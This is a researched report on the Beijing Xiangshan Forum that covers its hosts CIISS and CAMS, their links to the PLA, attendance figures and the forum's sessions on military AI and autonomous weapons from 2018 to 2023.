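# The China Institute for International Strategic Studies and the Beijing Xiangshan Forum

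## CIISS and its part in organizing the forum

The Beijing Xiangshan Forum is China's main international conference on defence and security. Defence ministers, serving and retired officers, scholars and delegates from international organizations attend it in Beijing. The China Association for Military Science (CAMS) started the forum in 2006 as a meeting on Asia-Pacific security. Since 2015 CAMS has co-hosted it with the China Institute for International Strategic Studies (CIISS), a Beijing think tank. The programme now includes military AI, which has uses ranging from logistics to weapons.

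Both hosts have ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party through its Central Military Commission. Neither host is a ministry, which suits a forum that brings officials and scholars together. Diplomats classify security talks by who attends. Only officials take part in a Track 1 dialogue. A Track 2 dialogue brings together scholars and retired officials, and no serving official speaks in an official capacity. A Track 1.5 dialogue mixes the two groups, so a defence minister and a professor may speak at the same event. According to *Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, an online encyclopedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, the forum began as Track 2 and moved up to Track 1.5 in 2014.

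The political scientist David Shambaugh wrote in *China's International Relations Think Tanks* (2002) that Beijing had come to value Track 2 talks as a place to test foreigners' reactions to policy ideas. He added that Chinese think tank staff sometimes carry messages that official channels cannot.

CIISS describes itself on the website of the Challenges Forum, an international partnership on peacekeeping to which it belongs. Challenges Forum's *China* describes CIISS as a "national non-governmental academic organization" dating from October 1979. A Council leads it and elects the chairman and vice-chairmen. CIISS studies international strategy and security, maintains contacts with foreign institutes, and provides advice and research to government and military departments and to companies, serving "as their think tank". Its Chinese name ends in *xuehui*, meaning a learned society, which fits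 the elected council better than "institute" does.

CIISS was working with the armed forces well before the forum began. In 2004 CIISS and the defence ministry's peacekeeping office hosted what the Challenges Forum calls China's first high-level seminar on peacekeeping. CIISS and two Japanese foundations also hosted an exchange programme for PLA and Japanese officers that began in 2001. *Managing the PLA's Military Diplomacy* (Sbragia and Allen, 2022) reports that more than 200 Chinese officers and about 130 Japanese officers had taken part by April 2018.

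### Whom CIISS answers to

Outside descriptions of CIISS disagree about who controls it. The directory On Think Tanks lists it as "independent", but cites only CIISS's own website, so the listing repeats CIISS's description of itself. Shambaugh wrote that no international relations think tank in China was independent, "although many profess such independence". With one possible exception, he placed them all under a government ministry, a department of the party's Central Committee or one of the PLA's general departments. "Non-governmental" may be a fair description of CIISS's legal form, but it is hard to believe as a description of who controls the institute.

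The claim that CIISS belongs to military intelligence dates back to at least 2000, when the American China analyst Michael Pillsbury called it "subordinate to the General Staff's Second Department". He made the claim in an appendix on Chinese research institutes, available online as the Federation of American Scientists' *Assessment Institutions*. The General Staff was then the PLA's central headquarters, and the Second Department was its intelligence service. CIISS's chairman at the time, General Xiong Guangkai, was also the deputy chief of the General Staff responsible for intelligence. Pillsbury wrote that foreigners could not visit the General Staff, so a few retired military attachés and civilians at CIISS offered the only "window" on what the General Staff and its intelligence officers thought.

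Pillsbury gives no source for the sentence about subordination. The nearby footnotes support other points, such as the scale of China's signals intelligence, and he credits some of the detail about the Second Department to interviews with unnamed people. Taken alone, the statement is therefore about as reliable as his contacts were, but the list of people who have run CIISS or worked there makes it believable.

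Xiong is the clearest case, since he was both head of PLA intelligence and chairman of CIISS. Pillsbury's list of CIISS authors also includes Chen Xiaogong, who was later defence attaché in Washington in 2000 and head of the General Staff's intelligence department in 2006, according to a biography from Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies. Yang Jun, a more recent example, fits Pillsbury's description of the retired attaché almost exactly. He is a retired senior colonel and former defence attaché in Lebanon, and CASSTT's *Senior Colonel Yang Jun (Retd)* introduces him as a senior research fellow at CIISS.

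Admiral Sun Jianguo chaired CIISS from 2013 to 2018. For most of that time he was a deputy chief of staff, as Xiong had been, but he had made his career in submarines. His chairmanship is good evidence that CIISS was tied to the top of the PLA staff, but weaker evidence that it was tied to intelligence in particular.

The PLA has long run its intelligence and its foreign relations close together, so the distinction may matter less than it seems. Sbragia and Allen trace the PLA's foreign affairs office to the 1950s, when it took guidance from both the defence ministry and the Second Department, and report that one of the deputy chiefs of staff has always been responsible for military diplomacy. Pillsbury warned against equating the Second Department with the US Defense Intelligence Agency, because its head also seemed to represent the PLA in foreign policy discussions and often went abroad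 on public diplomacy. A deputy chief of staff who chairs CIISS could therefore be acting as an intelligence chief, as the PLA's diplomat, or as both. Bates Gill and James Mulvenon's *Chinese Military-Related Think Tanks and Research Institutions* (2002) describes institutes across the PLA as carrying out intelligence, exchange and research work side by side.

Pillsbury's account is also old, and the body he named no longer exists in that form. In 2016 the Central Military Commission broke up the PLA's four general departments, and a Joint Staff Department replaced the General Staff. Sun stayed on at CIISS through the change while serving as a deputy chief of the new department, which suggests that CIISS became linked to that department. Chen Guangjun succeeded him in 2018, and On Think Tanks still listed Chen as leader in 2023, without giving a rank or any other post. It is therefore reasonable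 to call CIISS a think tank of the PLA's central staff with roots in its intelligence service, but this evidence does not show that military intelligence controls it today.

John Dotson, then editor of the Jamestown Foundation's journal on Chinese politics, *China Brief*, covered the 2019 forum there in *The Xiangshan Forum and Emerging Themes in PRC Military Diplomacy*. The article describes CIISS in passing as "a state think tank affiliated with the PRC Foreign Ministry". It cites the forum's website for that sentence, but the citation may cover only the names of the hosts.

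He had probably confused CIISS with the China Institute of International Studies (CIIS), which does belong to the Foreign Ministry. Shambaugh dates CIIS to 1956, when Mao, shocked that his advisers had not foreseen the upheavals in Hungary and Poland, ordered an institute set up under the ministry. It took its present name in 1973. Pillsbury treats the two institutes separately and writes that CIIS is funded from the ministry's budget, includes diplomats on rotation among its writers, and has little interest in military questions. The Chinese names are hard to confuse, since the one for CIIS refers to "international problems" and the one for CIISS to "international strategy".

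Four years earlier, in Dotson's own journal, *Chinese Military Think Tanks* (Menegazzi, 2015) had instead listed CIISS among the most prominent military think tanks and named CIIS as the Foreign Ministry's main one. Even Menegazzi wrote "CISS" a few lines later where she evidently meant the ministry's CIIS. CISS is the usual short name of a third body, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, which is not a host of the forum. Dotson's one unexplained phrase from 2019 is weak evidence by comparison.

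### CAMS and the Academy of Military Sciences

CAMS, the other host, has a clearer affiliation. Dotson describes it as subordinate to the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institution, and no other source contradicts him on this. Its English name varies, and "China Military Science Society" is a common version. Some writers name the Academy as host instead of CAMS. The entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, for example, credits CAMS with founding the forum but names the Academy as co-host from 2015.

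The Academy was an unlikely organization to be behind an international conference. Founded in 1958, it had more than 500 professional military staff when Pillsbury described it in 2000. They did analysis for the Central Military Commission and the General Staff and wrote on doctrine and future warfare. A full general usually led it. Pillsbury judged it the most secretive of the Chinese institutes and the one that foreigners visited least. Its staff rarely travelled, and foreign delegations needed an extensive review before they could enter the compound. In 2006, CAMS was inviting foreigners to a security forum. An association with a scholarly name let the Academy deal with outsiders without admitting them to its compound, though whether anyone planned it for that purpose is a guess.

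The two hosts also share people. A biography published by the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, describes a Senior Colonel Chen as simultaneously a senior research fellow at the Academy, secretary-general of CAMS's international military branch and an adviser to CIISS. Pillsbury lists General Wang Zhenxi among the CIISS authors and describes him as a senior officer of the Academy, where he had headed the department of foreign military studies after six years as an attaché in Yugoslavia and Romania. Two cases do not establish a pattern, but they make it risky to treat CAMS and CIISS as separate camps that bargain over the forum.

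### What each host does

CIISS is undoubtedly a co-host of the forum. A notice by NISCSS (2019), a Chinese institute for South China Sea studies, names CAMS and CIISS as joint organizers of that year's forum, and China Daily (2024), a state newspaper, does the same for 2024. The Singapore Ministry of Defence's *Minister Chan Chun Sing to Make Introductory Visit to China* (2025) also describes the two bodies as co-organizers of the forum at which the minister was about to speak. The starting date of 2015 is less well supported because it comes from the encyclopedia entry.

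The two bodies also hosted the preparatory "navigator meeting" that opened in Beijing on 8 May 2026. Jiang (2026), in *Beijing Xiangshan Forum navigator meeting tackles global hotspot issues*, a China Daily report based on the organizers' news release, counted more than 120 participants from over 40 countries and international organizations. Defence officials from Brazil, France, Russia, Malaysia, South Africa and Singapore were due to speak, along with scholars from China, the United States and Europe. The round tables had four subjects:

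- international order and the rule of law
- new security challenges in the Asia-Pacific
- responsibility for common international security
- managing the risks of emerging technologies in military use

The last of these is the item on the published agenda closest to AI. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that the meeting would run for two days and include a session for the forum's twentieth anniversary. The organizers told Jiang that the meeting would prepare for the full forum in the autumn, which makes it the most likely place for foreign guests to influence the programme. Neither report names any speakers or attributes a specific task to CAMS or CIISS.

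More is known about the secretariat, and the evidence links it to the Academy. A second Asan Institute biography introduces Senior Colonel Zhao Xiaozhuo as director of the forum's Secretariat Office and a senior fellow at the Academy's Institute of War Studies. He worked in the Academy's department of foreign military studies from 1994 to 2017. *YAO Yunzhu* (2024), from Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies, describes Yao, a retired major general from the Academy, as a senior consultant to the secretariat. Tsinghua University's CISS includes her in its list of experts and gives her affiliation as senior adviser to CAMS. If these two are typical, CAMS and the Academy do the daily work and CIISS is the junior partner. But two people are a small sample, and CIISS may well have people in the same office.

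It is harder to tell whether CIISS officers chair or address sessions. Some chairs come from outside the host organisations. Wu Shicun, the president of NISCSS, chaired part of the 2019 programme and spoke on a panel about the South China Sea. Li (2025), in *IISS President Prof. Yu Tiejun Attends the 12th Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, reports that Yu, of Peking University, chaired the first half of a session on the Second World War and the international order. Both notices come from the institutes these men lead, which had no reason to mention anybody from CIISS, so the lack of any mention is not evidence that CIISS officers don't chair or speak.

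The notices also don't state who sets the agenda, decides on the invitations or pays. The PLA's leadership must have a large say. The defence minister typically hosts the event, according to *China and Russia take aim at US at Chinese military forum*, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard's report on the 2023 meeting. *From Pandemic to Purges* (2026), a study from the US Marine Corps University, counts the 2025 forum among the events that the PLA hosted. One possible coordinator is the Central Military Commission's Office for International Military Cooperation, which manages the PLA's dealings with foreign militaries. Sbragia and Allen list thirteen events from 2018 to 2022 that the defence ministry's English website connected with that office, and the forum is not among them. But they note that the ministry publicizes such events unevenly, so the omission does not rule out the office's involvement.

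The exchange with Japan hints at how the arrangement might work. CIISS was officially the Chinese co-host, but Major General Ci Guowei, a deputy director of that same office, led the 25 PLA officers who visited Japan in April 2018. CIISS may similarly lend its name to the forum while serving officers elsewhere in the PLA make the decisions. Sbragia and Allen do not describe who planned the Japanese visits or chose the officers, however, so CIISS may also do much more.

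## How the forum grew from 2006 to 2026

The forum first met in Beijing on 23 October 2006 as the International Forum of the Chinese Society for Military Science. Its name did not yet include Xiangshan, the "Fragrant Hills" outside the capital. It then met every two years. Zhou Bo, an official in the PLA's international cooperation office, told Liu and Sun (2019), in *Chinese military always a force for peace and justice*, that it was "initially a small forum held for scholars". *13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum All Set on Schedule* (2026), from the military's own news site, China Military Online, puts the early attendance at just over ten countries.

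The big change came in 2014, when the organizers made the meeting annual and moved it up to Track 1.5, starting with the fifth edition. CIISS became co-host in 2015. In 2018 the forum took its present name by adding "Beijing" to the front.

The enlarged 2015 forum followed a quarrel at the 2014 Shangri-La Dialogue, the yearly defence meeting that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, organizes in Singapore. General Wang Guanzhong of the PLA responded there to American criticism of China's South China Sea policy. *The Xiangshan Forum and Asia’s ‘New Security Architecture’*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, calls his response a "fist-thumping outburst". A brief debate followed in Beijing about whether China should keep attending. RUSI saw the enlarged forum as an attempt to move the discussion of Asian security out of Western control. The order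 of events is consistent with that view, but RUSI's best evidence of motive is a line in China Daily about China needing a "louder voice", and the expansion may have been under way before the quarrel.

Since switching to an annual schedule in 2014, the forum has met only nine times in thirteen years. The Vivekananda International Foundation's *Sixth Xiangshan Forum* (2015) dates the sixth edition to 16–18 October 2015. The eighth met in 2018, with only the seventh in between, so there was no forum in one of the two years 2016 and 2017. The ninth followed in October 2019, and the tenth didn't meet until October 2023.

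Covid-19 accounts for most of the missing ones. The tenth forum was due in 2020, and a defence ministry spokesman was still calling it postponed in Xinhua's *Beijing Xiangshan Forum to hold workshops in October* (2021). In the meantime the organizers ran smaller events:

- On 1 and 2 December 2020 they held a seminar at a Beijing hotel, with foreign experts joining by video, according to Shao, Wei and Wang (2020), in *Beijing Xiangshan Forum Video Workshops kick off*. The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye predicted a "cooperative rivalry" between the United States and China under Joe Biden, as Dai (2020), in *Beijing Xiangshan Forum calls for solidarity to combat global challenges*, reported.
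- On the evening of 15 September 2021 they held a seminar on Afghanistan alone, a month after the Taliban took power. The agenda survives as the Beijing Xiangshan Forum's *The Strategic Trends after the Changed Situation in Afghanistan* (2021).
- In October 2021 more than 50 scholars from over 20 countries and international organizations joined a webinar, according to Zhang (2021), in *Experts seek ways for countries to enhance mutual trust, consensus*. Dan Smith, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, spoke on a panel about strategic stability, as SIPRI confirms.

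These were mainly meetings of experts, more like the 2006 forum than the 2019 one, and the organizers did not number them as editions. The Shangri-La Dialogue was not held in 2020 or 2021 either, according to Reuters (2026), but it resumed in June 2022, more than a year before the Xiangshan Forum.

### What the attendance figures count

Reports on the forum gave totals of around 500 people until 2024 and close to 2,000 by 2026. Much of that rise comes from counting different groups of people. The 2024 figure below is from Li's *China kicks off top security forum amid global tensions* (2024), a report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The 2025 figures are from Jiang's *Forum eyes world peace and stability* (2025). The 2026 total is from Feng and Li's *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security* (2026), and the number of senior officials that year is from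 China Daily's *13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum welcomes nearly 100 delegations* (2026).

| Year | Total | Whom the total covers | Senior officials | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 500 | participants from 60 countries | 14 defence ministers | RUSI |
| 2019 | more than 530 | participants from 76 official delegations | 23 defence ministers, 6 army chiefs | Liu and Sun |
| 2024 | more than 500 | "representatives" from over 90 countries | – | Li |
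| 2025 | about 1,800 | participants, observers and journalists | 33 defence ministers or chiefs of staff | Jiang |
| 2026 | about 2,000 | official representatives, experts, scholars and observers | more than 60 ministers or military chiefs | Feng and Li; China Daily |

The 2019 total covers people who came with official delegations, and CAMS compiled it from confirmations before the forum opened. The 2025 total includes everyone who registered, including the press. But that definition varies, since a week later CGTN (2025) gave "more than 1,800" for official representatives, scholars and observers, without mentioning journalists. Li's "representatives" of 2024 are probably official delegates too, because their number is close to the 2019 total and the whole forum is unlikely to have more than tripled in a single year.

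Official delegations are a better measure of growth. Their number rose from 76 in 2019 to nearly 100 in 2026, an increase of about 30 per cent. Both recent counts of "more than 100" include regions and international organizations as well as countries, so the number of states is lower than the total.

The number of senior guests has grown faster, though the last two figures are not directly comparable. Jiang's 33 were defence ministers or chiefs of staff. The defence ministry's figure of more than 60 for 2026 covers chiefs of general staff and anyone of ministerial rank or above, so it may include officials unconnected to a defence ministry.

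### The programme in 2026

The 2026 forum ran from Tuesday 15 to Thursday 17 September and formally opened on the second day. Feng and Shen (2026) reported in *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum* that about 200 experts and scholars joined officials and officers for eight preliminary sessions on the Tuesday. Subjects included the South China Sea, China's relations with Japan and the governance of AI safety. In one of the conversations that the organizers billed as "high-end interviews", Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, discussed US–China relations with David Finkelstein of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organization.

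Ministers do most of their speaking in the four plenary sessions. According to Xinhua's *Upcoming Xiangshan Forum in Beijing to focus on advancing stability, security* (2026), these covered international order and strategic stability, local conflicts and how to end them, security risks in the Asia-Pacific, and the role of developing countries. Eight parallel sessions took up narrower questions, such as the safety of sea lanes. The organizers also attached the fourth China-Africa Peace and Security Forum to the event. The forum's format has changed much less than its guest list. RUSI counted four plenaries in 2015, and Jiang describes four plenaries and eight parallel sessions in 2025.

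The organizers put some of the most sensitive subjects, including Ukraine and the Middle East, into closed seminars. There were eight in 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Senior Colonel Li Fei of CAMS said beforehand that privacy would help people with different views speak frankly. Jean Christophe von Pfetten, who chairs a British institute for strategic studies, told Xinhua that Ukrainians and Russians sat at the same table at a closed seminar he attended in 2025. Outsiders can learn what happens in these seminars only from participants, so the seminars are the hardest part of the forum to judge, though their privacy may also make them the most useful.

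### Who comes, and who goes to Singapore

The rank of the American delegation has changed almost every year. The Standard reported that the Pentagon sent its China country director, Cynthia Xanthi Carras, in 2023. In 2024 it sent Michael Chase, a deputy assistant secretary of defence. Beijing said the choice showed "unprecedented focus" on the forum, but analysts told Li that Chase's rank was about normal. In 2025 the only official American envoy was the defence attaché from the embassy in Beijing. StratNews Global's *China To Launch Security Forum As Regional Tensions Rise*, which draws on Reuters, quotes a Pentagon spokesperson calling the attaché "the appropriate level of representation".

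In 2026 Carras was due to lead the US delegation again, by then with responsibility for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, according to Advance.hr's *Kina otvara svoj sigurnosni forum* (2026), a Croatian summary of a Reuters story. *The continued resumption of China-US security dialogue sends multiple signals* (2026), in the state tabloid Global Times, treated this as good news but conceded that the level "does not break with established practice". That is correct, since Carras had led the delegation three years earlier and her new post of principal director still ranks below Chase's. The level had risen only in comparison with 2025, when an attaché led the delegation.

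Other Western governments have mostly limited their participation. In 2023 many stayed away or sent small, junior teams, and in 2025 most Western and allied militaries again planned low-level delegations. South Korea sent an official from a defence university. Germany may be an exception. *The Xiangshan Forum in Beijing*, an assessment by Galia Lavi of the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, lists the German defence minister among the 2024 guests. A serving minister would have been an unusually senior visitor, and Lavi may mean a former one.

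Southeast Asian governments send ministers to the forum. In 2024, Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, told the audience in Chinese that he was speaking there for the sixth time (Ng (2024), *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen*). His successor, Chan Chun Sing, and Malaysia's defence minister both planned to attend in 2025. In 2026 the defence ministers of Vietnam, Thailand, Singapore and Cambodia took part in the plenaries, while Malaysia was due to send a deputy minister. According to Advance.hr, many of these states want both an American military presence in the region and good relations with China, so their attendance should not be read as a choice of Beijing over Washington.

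China treats the Shangri-La Dialogue much as Western governments treat Xiangshan. It has sent delegations since 2007, but its defence minister attended only in 2011, in 2019 and from 2022 to 2024. In 2015 it sent Admiral Sun Jianguo, then chairman of CIISS, whom RUSI describes as head of PLA intelligence. If RUSI is right, CIISS still had a link to intelligence under Sun, even though his career had been in submarines.

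China's defence minister, Dong Jun, stayed away from the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore again in 2026. In *The Shangri-La Dialogue at 23*, a commentary from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, Ho (2026) considers his absence a wasted opportunity. He argues that Beijing has long regarded the meeting as a stage for Western views and relies on Xiangshan to set its own agenda. The veteran Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan gave Beijing's suspicion some support when he told Reuters that the dialogue was always mainly about anchoring the United States in Southeast Asia.

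The Xiangshan Forum in Beijing now draws more people than the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, which had nearly 600 delegates from 59 countries in 2022, according to Brookings' *America and China present dueling narratives at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2022). Higher-ranking Americans attend the Shangri-La Dialogue, and they take questions there. In 2026, Japan's defence minister used the question period to press Pete Hegseth, the US war secretary, about regional fears that American commitment was weakening.

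### Open or scripted

Dong Jun told the 2026 opening session that the forum had stayed true to "equality, openness, inclusiveness, and mutual learning". Many guests agreed. Wu Shicun, who has chaired sessions, said that even the defence minister of a small developing country gets to speak. *Beijing Xiangshan Forum at 20* (Xu, 2026) quotes the German researcher Bernt Berger, who found the participants more "on eye level" with one another. Feng and Li saw Iranian and American representatives attend the same discussion, and Russians and Ukrainians share a stage.

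Chinese state media chose whom to interview and which answers to print, so the praise is weak evidence. The evidence that rivals mix at the forum is better, because some of it comes from outside Chinese state media. William Choong, writing in Singapore's *Straits Times*, reported fierce clashes between American and Chinese scholars at the 2025 forum. The Ukrainian defence attaché and other officials walked out while a Russian minister spoke. In *What Xiangshan's progress tells us about Chinese power*, Choong (2025) concludes that the forum is outgrowing its reputation for being "staid and scripted".

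Reuters called the forum "highly choreographed" in 2024, in Chen's *Beijing kicks off annual defence forum amid multiple regional disputes*, and still described it as "tightly scripted" in 2026. Before the 2025 meeting, diplomats and analysts told Torode (2025), in *China set to open security forum amid regional tensions*, that they expected Chinese officials to use it to promote Xi Jinping's vision of world order. Dong attacked "bullying" in his speech, and Southeast Asian defence chiefs took turns criticizing unilateral actions, including US tariffs, according to Sim and Zhao, in *China’s defence minister warns against Western ‘bullying’, rallies regional allies*. The speakers didn't all follow one line, however. According to MINDEF's *Mr Chan* (2025), Singapore's minister used his plenary slot to defend the rules-based order and to ask both large and small countries to uphold it.

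INSS has the most detailed account of how the two sides of the forum fit together. Lavi found that Chinese ideas dominated the 2024 meeting, above all the Global Security Initiative, Xi's 2022 proposal to settle conflicts through dialogue rather than force or sanctions. Speakers from developing countries thanked China and called for a new world order. Nobody raised the high-risk loans, environmental damage and lost jobs that some of those countries complain about, and China did not have to answer for its conduct in the South China Sea. Writing for an Israeli institute, Lavi also faults speakers on the Middle East for ignoring the wish of Iran and Hamas to destroy Israel.

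Yet Lavi also describes a session in which Wu Xinbo of Fudan University and Rick Waters, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, argued openly. Wu wanted to define the US-China relationship, while Waters wanted to examine what each country did. Waters criticized China's behaviour at sea and its nuclear build-up, then moved on to Taiwan and fentanyl exports. Neither man conceded, but both wanted the talks to continue.

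That session differed from the rest partly because of who attended. Lavi writes that only a few Americans came and that they mainly attended the sessions on US–China relations, Africa and AI. In other sessions, moderators and speakers could condemn Washington's "warmongering policy" without an American there to reply. Western governments that send junior delegations are therefore partly responsible for the one-sidedness they dislike.

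Three of the four plenaries in 2015 had no Western speakers, although Americans such as the China scholar David Lampton were at the forum. RUSI found those plenaries full of phrases like "win-win collaboration" and said that only the American participants offered any realism. The organizers now admit people more freely and tolerate real arguments in the smaller sessions, but the plenaries, which get most of the publicity, still look scripted.

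Some foreign guests attend to learn about China's military. James Char, a China security scholar in Singapore, expected visitors in 2025 to press PLA officers for technical details of the weapons China had paraded two weeks earlier. Diplomats also hoped to learn who was in command after the purge of more than a dozen generals.

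## AI at the forum from 2018 to 2025

Every full meeting of the forum from 2018 to 2025 included a discussion of AI. The session titles shifted from AI's effect on war towards AI governance (the rules and institutions that guide how people develop and use it), but the arguments changed less. Foreign delegates wrote the best accounts of the 2018 session. Most of what is known about 2025 comes from Chinese state media, which seldom report disagreement.

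### 2018: AI and the conduct of warfare

On 25 October 2018 the organizers held a two-part session on "Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Conduct of Warfare". The programme for the first part, reproduced in NATO's *Simultaneous Session 4*, described AI-enabled command systems and unmanned platforms as already in "extensive use". Its questions for the speakers included where AI was most likely to replace people and how it should change thinking about war, but none concerned law or limits.

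Rose Gottemoeller, NATO's deputy secretary general, spoke mainly about new threats. She said a "hybrid" attack, which mixes military and other means, could trigger Article 5, the alliance's collective defence clause. Her most concrete example of AI was a disaster exercise in Serbia, where drones photographed the site and other machines searched the images for victims. She did not discuss limits on weapons.

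Claudio Bertolotti, a researcher in the Italian delegation, summarized the other speakers' remarks in *The military applications of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that Lu Jun of the Chinese Academy of Engineering discussed using facial recognition against terrorists and AI for unmanned vehicles. Atsushi Sunami, of a Japanese ocean policy institute, described how governments could base policy on data about people's interests and political leanings. The moderator, Xu Jie of the University of Leeds, warned that terrorists would also use AI as the know-how spread.

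Bertolotti's summaries are more reliable on the main points than on the details. He writes that Gottemoeller cited NATO summits in Lisbon and Wales, but in NATO's text of her remarks she cites Warsaw and a summit in July 2018. He also credits her with remarks about using AI to locate troops. Those remarks are not in NATO's text, though she may have made them in the discussion.

The second half dealt with AI and the "revolution in military affairs", a term for technological change that alters how armies organize and fight. The speakers disagreed about how much of war AI would take over, and Zeng Yi went furthest. Bertolotti, in *Artificial Intelligence and the evolution of warfare*, gives his post as vice-director general of the state arms maker Norinco. (He is not the Chinese AI ethics researcher of the same name.)

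"In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting," Zeng said. Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who had spoken in the first half, published the quotation in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), which dates the speech to 25 October and identifies Zeng's company as Norinco. Bertolotti does not repeat the line but independently places Zeng in the session, speaking on the same themes. Zeng also predicted that lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, would be commonplace by 2025.

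Zeng expected AI to change command as well. He compared today's mechanized equipment to the human hand and future AI systems to the brain, and said that an "AI cluster" might come to dominate a command structure that people dominate now. Allen notes that Zeng did not elaborate. He may have meant software that advises commanders or replaces them, and the difference matters for human control, the requirement that people keep judgment and authority over the use of force.

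The two accounts differ on one of Zeng's main claims, probably because of translation. In CNAS's version, he said that "intelligence supremacy" would be the core of future warfare. Bertolotti took this to mean supremacy in "the intelligence sector", which suggests spying. Chinese officers use "intelligentized" to describe warfare built on AI, so Zeng more likely meant having better AI.

Other speakers expected less of AI. Major General Praveen Chandra Kharbanda, of an Indian army think tank, expected robots to support troops but not replace them entirely. Zafar Nawaz Jaspal, a Pakistani professor of international relations, thought AI was nearly ready for use on the battlefield but not for planning campaigns or strategy, a view that is hard to reconcile with Zeng's idea of AI as the brain. Jaspal added that AI would stop being decisive in a ground battle between equally capable armies, but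 he still wanted more investment in it.

Leonid Konik, head of the Russian company ComNews, came closest to discussing rules. He said that ethical limits determine how far each country takes AI, and that those who ignore ethics will lead on the battlefield. If he was right, a country that restrains itself alone will lose ground, which is a good reason to negotiate limits that bind everyone. Bertolotti does not report anyone drawing this conclusion.

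Other speakers at the 2018 forum also discussed AI. Major General Ding Xiangrong, of the Central Military Commission's General Office, said the day before that China aimed to "narrow the gap" with the leading military powers through information technology and "intelligent technology". General Wang Ning of the People's Armed Police described using face recognition and big data in Xinjiang and claimed to have intercepted 1,200 terror organizations as they planned attacks. CNAS quotes the claim but adds that AI surveillance has aided the persecution of the region's Uighurs. The EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 8th Beijing Xiangshan Forum in Beijing* (2018) says that the institute's researcher Lora Saalman spoke on an AI panel but does not report what she said.

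People in Beijing were already discussing rules for military AI by then, but the forum's organizers chose other questions for the programme. At another conference in the city in July 2018, Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, had called for cooperation to prevent the threat of AI from arising. A PLA think tank scholar privately supported "mechanisms that are similar to arms control", though he warned that AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor.

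CNAS weighed this concern against China's actions. Chinese companies were exporting increasingly autonomous armed drones. In April 2018 China told the United Nations that it supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that Allen thought the ban would be useless. He called the narrow definition the strongest sign that China might be insincere. But he did not think the arms programmes alone proved insincerity, because states often deplore an arms race while taking part in it.

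### 2019: fewer casualties, easier wars

At the 2019 forum, Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general who advises the forum's secretariat, made the clearest argument that military AI might be dangerous even if it works. She said that sending machines to fight might make war "more acceptable" by preventing casualties, but "in the same way it also makes war easier", according to Huang's report in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*. In 2018, a Chinese official had told Allen of a similar fear, that AI "will lower the threshold of military action".

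Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A government deciding whether to start a war weighs the possible gains against the costs, and the deaths of its own soldiers are among the hardest costs to defend at home.
2. Machines take over some of the jobs in which soldiers die.
3. The government can then expect fewer deaths on its own side, while the possible gains stay the same.
4. Some wars that would have looked too costly now look worth fighting, so governments start more of them.

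Machines could therefore save lives in each war and still increase total deaths. If they halved the deaths in an average war but governments fought three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half. The people saved would also be mainly soldiers on the side that owns the machines, since the argument includes no protection for soldiers or civilians on the other side.

The argument holds only if fear of losing soldiers does much to restrain leaders. If they mainly fear sanctions, defeat or nuclear retaliation, taking soldiers off the battlefield changes little. Casualties must also hurt leaders politically, which happens only if the public learns about the deaths and can punish those responsible. The argument therefore applies best to countries with a free press and competitive elections, and less to governments that can hide their losses.

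Machines could also make some crises less dangerous. A government that loses an unmanned aircraft has no dead crew to avenge, so it may find it easier not to retaliate. Yao's conclusion depends on the increase in attacks outweighing this reduction in escalation. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Huang's report contains no evidence on it.

A second worry in 2019 was that AI was widening the technological gap between powerful countries and the rest, a view Huang attributes to an academic. This gap makes Yao's problem worse, because an attacker can expect few casualties only if the other side cannot hit back at its people. Machines therefore lower the threshold most when a strong state attacks a weak one. Jaspal's 2018 point about evenly matched armies supports the same conclusion, since AI gives the biggest advantage where the two sides are unequal. A weak state may still adapt;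 Konik had pointed out that the Taliban changed their tactics in response to drones.

Saalman returned in 2019 and warned that a race to develop AI, especially for weapons, could destabilize the global order. According to the EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 9th Beijing Xiangshan Forum in Beijing*, she spoke in Chinese about AI's effect on nuclear risk and drew on a report she had edited with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Her warning was similar to Yao's, so the published remarks from 2019 contain less disagreement than those from 2018.

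### 2023: the Red Cross and China's initiative

The organizers scheduled a session on strengthening the international security governance of AI for the next full forum, in October 2023. Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), was due to speak at it. The ICRC, based in Geneva, acts as guardian of international humanitarian law, the law of war. Davison had also attended the forum in 2019, when his panel discussed science, technology and international security.

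Davison's views appear in an article written before the session, the ICRC's *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, which refers to the forum as an event "later this month". A shorter version, *AI's use deserves a humanitarian view* (Davison, 2023), appeared on China Daily's Hong Kong site on 30 October, the day before the ICRC's vice-president gave a keynote at the forum. Davison may have said something different at the session.

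He warned that military uses of AI could make autonomous weapons more dangerous, increase the harm to civilians from cyber operations and information warfare, and weaken the role of human judgment in war. He thought using AI to direct decisions about nuclear weapons was among the most worrying ideas.

The limits he proposed apply only to autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants states to prohibit those that target people directly and those whose effects are unpredictable, such as weapons controlled by machine learning, and to place specific restrictions on the rest. Machine learning systems are trained on data and may react to new situations in ways their users did not foresee. The law of war requires the people who plan an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm, which they cannot do properly if they don't know what the weapon will strike.

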